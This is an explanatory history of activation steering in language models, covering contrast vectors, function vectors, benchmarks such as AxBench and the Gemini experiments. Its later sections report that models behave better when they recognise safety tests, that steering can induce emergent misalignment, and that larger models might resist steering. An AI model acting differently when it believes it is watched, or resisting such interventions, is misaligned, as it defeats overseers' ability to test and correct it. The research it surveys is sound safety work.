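The contrast vector produces the largest gains. For every question, the program runs the model with both instructions, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the run that produces the answer. It does this one layer at a time, because an edit in an early layer changes the activations in later layers. This is close to activation addition with a new vector for each input, and it takes more than three times the normal computation. LoRRA trains small extra matrices to reproduce the effect, so it changes the weights and isn't activation steering.

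The fixed vectors achieved much less. The reading vector beat the variant of activation addition by 0.4 points on the smaller model, or about three of the 817 questions, and by 3.6 points on the larger one. The variant used the difference at the last token only, which Zou and colleagues found worked better than the original, so the comparison seems fair to activation addition.

They also compared ways of finding a direction for utility (how pleasant a situation is). A logistic probe best distinguished pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones, but adding its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between the average activations for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios performed best overall. Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern with truthfulness, which makes it less likely that either result was peculiar to one dataset.

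Representation engineering is best described as an extension of activation addition rather than an independent discovery. Hendrycks, who had argued with Turner's team about novelty in May, was the paper's last author. The paper cites the posts, the August preprint and Inference-Time Intervention, and says it builds on this line of work. It also draws on research that Turner's team didn't start, including the 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues on finding what models represent as true.

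### Vectors from worked examples

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it may answer "slow". In October 2023, two groups reported that the model stores the task in a form that researchers can move to another prompt.

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts and averaged the activations at the last token. They then added this average to the residual stream while the model processed a single word with no examples. When they added it at layer 12, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

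To get a better vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They ran GPT-J on prompts with scrambled answers, such as "hot → small, big → slow", from which the task is hard to infer. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correctly answered prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for all 448 heads and kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

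v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The contrast between correct and scrambled examples only serves to choose the heads, and no subtraction enters the vector itself. Todd and colleagues added it to the stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy was:

| | Scrambled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of the whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
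| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Results without examples varied between tasks, from about 20 per cent for the past tense to 83 per cent for capital cities. In Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the average without examples was 83.8 per cent.

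The antonym task also shows that the vector can't be a simple offset between words, like the one from "king" to "queen". If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then

hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The function vector must therefore cause later layers to look up the opposite of whatever word they receive. Consistent with this, the vector worked in early and middle layers but had almost no effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues also built a different vector to favour the same 100 top words, but it produced the right antonym only 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

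"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" showed that some function vectors could be combined. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", produced a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list. With this vector, GPT-J was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten worked examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was right 6 per cent of the time with the combined vector and 45 per cent with the examples.

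Hendel and colleagues argued that in-context learning compresses the examples into a single "task vector", which the model then uses to process the question. Ilharco and colleagues had already used this term for differences between weights. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) follows Hendel and colleagues' definition and obtains a vector for each layer from 100 prompts with 60 examples each. It then runs the model on a question with no examples, replaces the activations at the last token of one layer with the vector, and measures accuracy over 100 questions. It repeats this for other layers to choose the best one. Replacing activations in this way is more like clamping a neuron than adding a steering vector.

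Liu and co-authors' in-context vectors also condense a few worked examples into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) both describe function vectors, task vectors and in-context vectors as concurrent, but this establishes only that they appeared at about the same time. In-context vectors came a month after the other two, so Liu and co-authors could have read the earlier papers but would hardly have had time to build a whole project on them.

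*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) says that Hendel et al. and Todd et al. made their discoveries independently. The evidence supports this. Both papers appeared in the same month and share no authors, and the first version of Todd et al.'s function-vector paper doesn't cite Hendel et al.

It is less clear how independent the work on function vectors was of earlier steering research. The first version of the function vectors paper cites Mikolov and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues, and Ilharco and colleagues, but not Turner, Subramani or Inference-Time Intervention. The GPT-2 post had been public for five months by then. Two of the paper's authors, Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau, had written another 2023 paper with Hernandez, who led the work on REMEDI, and Wattenberg, who worked on Inference-Time Intervention. So they had probably heard of activation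 editing, whether or not they knew of the GPT-2 post.

Todd and colleagues asked a different question, how a model represents a task, and answered it with methods from research on tracing causes inside networks. Function vectors are therefore best regarded as parallel work that probably owed nothing specific to activation addition. The same is likely true of task vectors. Geva, who co-wrote the task vectors paper, had already changed GPT-2's output by clamping neurons in 2022, so that group had its own experience of editing activations.

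### Two extensions in December

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which Turner co-wrote, builds directly on activation addition. To reduce noise, it averages over hundreds of contrast pairs instead of using a single pair of prompts, then adds the resulting mean-difference vector at every position after the user's prompt. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, the method still does not adjust for how strongly the model already shows the behaviour.

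*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* makes a steering vector without needing texts that have the opposite property. It averages a model's activations over texts with the wanted property, then subtracts the large component that the activations usually share whatever the text. Mean-centring improved results at GPT-J's best layer, but not at every layer.

### Common sources

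The groups that worked separately had read many of the same papers. The first versions of the papers led by Merullo, Li, Todd and Turner all cite Elhage and colleagues on the residual stream, as well as task arithmetic. Three of the four, along with the paper led by Zou, cite Mikolov and colleagues on word arithmetic.

The paper by Burns and colleagues, which also compared pairs of activations, was another link between these groups. Li and colleagues tested its truth direction against their own, Zou and colleagues compared their readings with it, and the maze researchers took the term "contrast pair" from it.

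After these papers, recording activations from one run and adding them to another was an obvious experiment, and an easy one for anyone with access to a model's internals. Subramani and colleagues had found their vectors by optimisation, and the remaining problem was to get a vector with less computation. Merullo and colleagues took a single feed-forward output, Li and colleagues compared labelled answers, and Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of selected attention heads.

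None of these three groups got its vector by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from those on another. Zou and colleagues did, but they knew and cited the earlier work. Nothing these groups did therefore contradicts the narrow claim by Turner's team that it was the first to steer a language model in this way, though several of them reached the broader idea independently.

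## Why the approach spread quickly

Papers mentioning steering went from few to many in the two years after Turner's team published its GPT-2 results. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) searched for "steer" in abstracts from NeurIPS and the main computational linguistics conferences, counting NeurIPS abstracts only if they also contained "LLM" or "language".

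| Year | Computational linguistics | NeurIPS | Total | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 3.0% |
| 2023 | 22 | 6 | 28 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 57 | 14 | 71 | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 128 | 60 | 188 | 6.5% |

The last column shows the steering total divided by the combined matches for steering, prompting, fine-tuning and variants of fine-tuning that use less compute. A paper that matched two of these searches counts twice in the denominator.

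The number of steering papers rose nearly sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, but language model research as a whole also grew fast. Steering's share relative to the other methods grew little before 2025, when it roughly doubled. These counts are imprecise because the search includes papers on methods that steer output probabilities and misses papers that use only the term "representation engineering".

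Follow-up work began much sooner than the conference figures suggest. LessWrong's index page *Activation Engineering* (2023) lists an August 2023 post by Nina Panickssery on steering a chat model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. She later led the work on contrastive activation addition. By February 2025, Wehner and colleagues had enough material for a survey. But the approach spread mainly among researchers. Braun wrote in 2025 that inconsistent results were still limiting the use of steering in real applications.

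### Cost and data

One plausible reason activation addition spread quickly is that it took less computation than either of its best-known predecessors. *Plug and Play Language Models* needed backward passes for every token, and Subramani and colleagues ran a separate search for every sentence. Turner and colleagues stressed that even nontechnical users could try an idea and see the result quickly.

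The 2019 method attracted followers, but partly because it was slow, many of them returned to adjusting the output probabilities, as in GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts.

Activation addition may have been more inviting than earlier methods because a user only had to type two prompts, without collecting hundreds of sentences or reading lists of neurons. Its low compute requirements can't fully explain its spread, because Suau and colleagues in 2020 and Geva and colleagues in 2022 could already choose neurons within minutes, but neither method became standard.

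Steering's ability to work without a dataset is a less likely reason for its adoption, since most researchers who adopted it soon began using one. Contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of pairs, and Ostermann and colleagues cite a finding that results become stable only with about 80 to 100 pairs per property. Researchers still commonly subtracted one set of activations from another, but they rarely relied on a single pair.

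### Open models

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers normally have only if the developer releases the weights. Researchers had open access to GPT-2 in 2019 and to GPT-J and OPT by mid-2022, before Meta released LLaMA. Turner's team did its main experiments on activation addition with GPT-2-XL, so the method's origin did not depend on LLaMA.

Meta's language models help explain why the approach spread quickly. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2, which included chat versions, in July. With GPT-2, researchers could change the topic or mood of a text. A chat model can also flatter its user, refuse a request or repeat a misconception, and these behaviours matter much more to people who study AI safety. Inference-Time Intervention used LLaMA and models fine-tuned from it, while Zou and colleagues and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation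 Addition* used the Llama 2 chat models.

Later model releases allowed much broader tests. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The results varied substantially from model to model, which had been easy to miss because earlier studies usually covered only a handful of models.

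### Software

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda first released in 2022, lets researchers record or edit the activations at any layer with a few lines of code. Turner's team also published a notebook where readers could test their own pairs of prompts. Some readers who commented on the GPT-2 post had run experiments themselves, so the method was evidently easy to reproduce.

*Plug and Play Language Models* already had public code in 2019, and Hugging Face hosted an online demonstration, so public code doesn't explain why steering spread quickly in 2023 but not in 2019. Steering also spread without a standard toolkit. In 2026, Ostermann and colleagues found that researchers still relied on custom code and manual tuning, whereas people who fine-tune models can use a mature shared library. Better software probably helped steering spread mostly among people who already worked on the insides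 of models.

### Interest in interpretability

A steering vector can test whether a direction found by a probe affects the output. Researchers needed such a test before 2023. Barez and colleagues date the most active period of probing research to 2016–2019, and by the end of it, researchers could read many properties from activations without knowing whether the models used them.

*Plug and Play Language Models* appeared at that time, but its edit changes with every token, so it leaves no single direction to compare with a probe's. Subramani and colleagues had fixed vectors, but each represented one sentence. Their sentiment direction was closer to what a probing researcher would want, although they used it only to rewrite known sentences. Researchers can compare a mean-difference vector for honesty with a probe's direction and test it on any prompt.

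Demand for this kind of test then grew with the use of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large learned set. Another language model usually labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To check a label, a researcher can strengthen the feature and see whether the output changes to match. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. The timing fits the rise in steering papers in 2025, though no one has measured how many of those papers came from this work.

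### Alignment programmes and funding

Turner's team published on a forum whose readers wanted ways to control future AI systems, while *Plug and Play Language Models* had addressed researchers who wanted to control generated text. AI safety institutions then supported further work. Panickssery wrote her post on sycophancy during MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research. Turner continued to study steering on an alignment team at Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for part of the work on AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

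This support better explains how steering research began than why it later spread to so many topics. By 2025, the computational linguistics conferences had more than twice as many steering papers as NeurIPS, and many researchers at those conferences study translation, bias or writing style rather than the control of advanced AI. No source gives the number of steering papers that received money from AI safety funders, so it is unknown how much this support contributed.

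### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic offered to the public for about a day in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed this feature at a very high value, and the resulting model could describe itself as the bridge.

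People could understand the result without knowing what an activation is. *Plug and Play Language Models* had produced equally odd texts, including one in which a pizza symbolised the love of God. But in 2019 few people outside the field used language models, and GPT-2 often wrote strange things without any steering.

Golden Gate Claude came a year after the GPT-2 post and after all the near-simultaneous work of 2023. Papers for NeurIPS 2024 were due the month it was released, so it could have had little influence on the 2024 figures either. It may have contributed to the rise in 2025. Wu and colleagues, for example, used "Golden Gate Bridge" as the concept to illustrate how AxBench works.

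### Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

The first version of Turner and colleagues' paper did not compare activation addition with competing methods on standard benchmarks, so the early interest can't have come from benchmark results. They later claimed the best results on two tasks, but eventually withdrew the claim.

AxBench provided a much larger comparison. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions served as negative examples. The methods used these examples either to find a direction or to train the model.

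To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and measured performance on the other five. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

where c, i and f are the three ratings, and S is zero if any of them is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that fluently describes the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0.

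A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text. Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

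LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only small additions to the weights. For the prompting result, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction for each concept, then placed that instruction before the user's request.

The mean-difference vector and the linear probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. This supports testing steering separately, because a direction's accuracy as a detector is a poor guide to its effect when added. Asking the model for the concept worked far better than adding the mean difference, so the results don't support the mean difference as a practical tool.

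Prompting also improved more with a larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the average for mean-difference steering stayed at about 0.24.

Editing activations could still work well. LoReFT, which came second, trains a small edit to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues grouped it with fine-tuning, but Ostermann and colleagues count this family of methods as steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, adds a fixed vector, as the mean-difference method does, but uses training to choose it. It scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference method. Training didn't always help, however. Another vector, trained directly to make the desired answers more likely, scored only 0.026.

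AxBench suits prompting in one respect, because the model has to mention a nameable concept and a user can ask it to. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and they say these labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract properties. They did not test activation addition with just one pair of prompts.

Some steering methods have performed better in later work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and relabel sparse-autoencoder features, and came close to AxBench's LoRA score. They call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting in that benchmark.

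On some tasks, steering has beaten prompting. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight vectors for reducing social biases, including those about age, gender and race. They tuned the vectors on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for bias, and report average improvements of 12.8 per cent on BBQ, 8.3 per cent on a second dataset and 1 per cent on a third. The vectors did better than prompting on all three datasets, but much of the benefit evidently depended on the data used for tuning.

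### Steering vectors on Gemini

Earlier papers had suggested that steering vectors could improve a model more than fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt could. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tested whether this held for a stronger model, the commercial Gemini 1.5.

Contrastive activation addition had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but in initial tests it didn't seem to carry over to 1.5. The researchers therefore used BiDPO, which trains a vector by gradient descent so that adding it should make the right answer to a question more likely than the wrong one, and subtracting it should do the reverse. They trained the vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Li and colleagues had used in 2023.

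| | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| BiDPO vector | about 91% | 92.6% |

The vector raised accuracy by about as much on the updated model as on the first one. The main change was that the updated model learned much more from examples in its prompt. Turner and Kurzeja later concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at this, which made steering look better than it was.

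Other encouraging results disappeared. Training on a single question had raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on the first version, but it gave no significant gain on the updated one. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred a steered model later preferred one given written instructions. An apparent improvement at recognising made-up answers came from a labelling error that had reversed the correct answers. When the researchers compared longer answers without knowing which were steered, they found that steering had made the answers slightly worse.

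Turner called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptical AI safety researcher who had predicted it better. Turner still thought steering had specific uses and offered clues about how language models work.

These results suggest that the hope of better performance encouraged research more than actual performance did. The project also didn't test the simplest methods on Gemini in any detail, because it had switched to a trained vector before the main experiments.

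### Uses that don't depend on beating a prompt

Researchers kept using steering after AxBench partly because many of them had goals other than finding the best way to produce a certain kind of text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Given a short description of a trait, their program writes instructions that encourage or discourage it, collects answers under both, and subtracts one set's average activations from the other's. Besides steering, they used the vectors to monitor changes in a model's character and to flag training data likely to cause them. They also added an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that training would shift the weights less toward that trait.

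It still matters which activations go into such an average. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure the same but varied the text that the activations came from, and whether they used its last token or averaged over all its tokens. They tested three chat models on tasks such as using many emojis, mentioning cats and refusing requests. Vectors from the last token of an instruction, just before the model answers, succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time on average. Averages over answers without the instruction succeeded 19.8 per cent of the time, even though those answers visibly showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, based on a small set of traits.

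Developers also began to use steering when testing their own models. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use, and telling it that the situation is real could make it more suspicious. An experimenter can instead weaken the internal directions associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* describes a similar experiment on an open model, which involved finding and steering sparse-autoencoder features for suspicion of being tested and for intent to murder.

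Steering may not remain reliable for this purpose. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that larger models may learn to resist vectors from simple contrast pairs, though it says more elaborate methods seem to work on the latest Claude models. This resistance has not been established, and the post calls for better experiments on it in larger models.

Researchers now also study steering itself as a safety problem. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and recorded how this changed its activations. When they added the average change to the original model's activations, the model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, though most of the categories had nothing to do with code.

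### How later papers tell the history

Recent papers often begin the history of steering in 2022 or 2023. Ye and colleagues introduce the technique with three works, one each by Subramani, Turner and Zou and their colleagues. Akar's list of common algorithms starts with activation addition, followed by contrastive activation addition, Inference-Time Intervention and representation engineering. Akar also describes activation addition as adding a vector at one token position, although the original method usually adds vectors at several.

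Cao and colleagues trace activation steering back to *Plug and Play Language Models*, but they also list task arithmetic as an example, even though it edits weights.

Introductions omit some work because of limited space or the paper's scope. Wehner and colleagues started their literature search from the 2023 papers led by Zou, Turner and Li. They limited the main survey to language models and discussed image generators separately. Braun's thesis begins with word embeddings. It notes that *Plug and Play Language Models* modifies a model's hidden states, but groups it with methods for controlling generation rather than with activation engineering.

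Ostermann and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts of steering's origins, tracing it to image generators and the sentiment neuron. But their section on origins omits the 2019 method and cites Radford and colleagues' work on generated faces as an example of variational autoencoders, though that work used a GAN. Turner and colleagues had credited the earlier work on smile vectors and word analogies, so they did not promote the shorter history.

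For Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic fixed one learned feature at a chosen value, which is closer to how Radford and colleagues clamped the sentiment neuron in 2017. A history that leaves out the work on neurons makes Golden Gate Claude look like a direct descendant of activation addition. Leaving out image models also omits a practical lesson. White corrected the smile vector by balancing the examples, which is also worth trying when averaging activations over texts.
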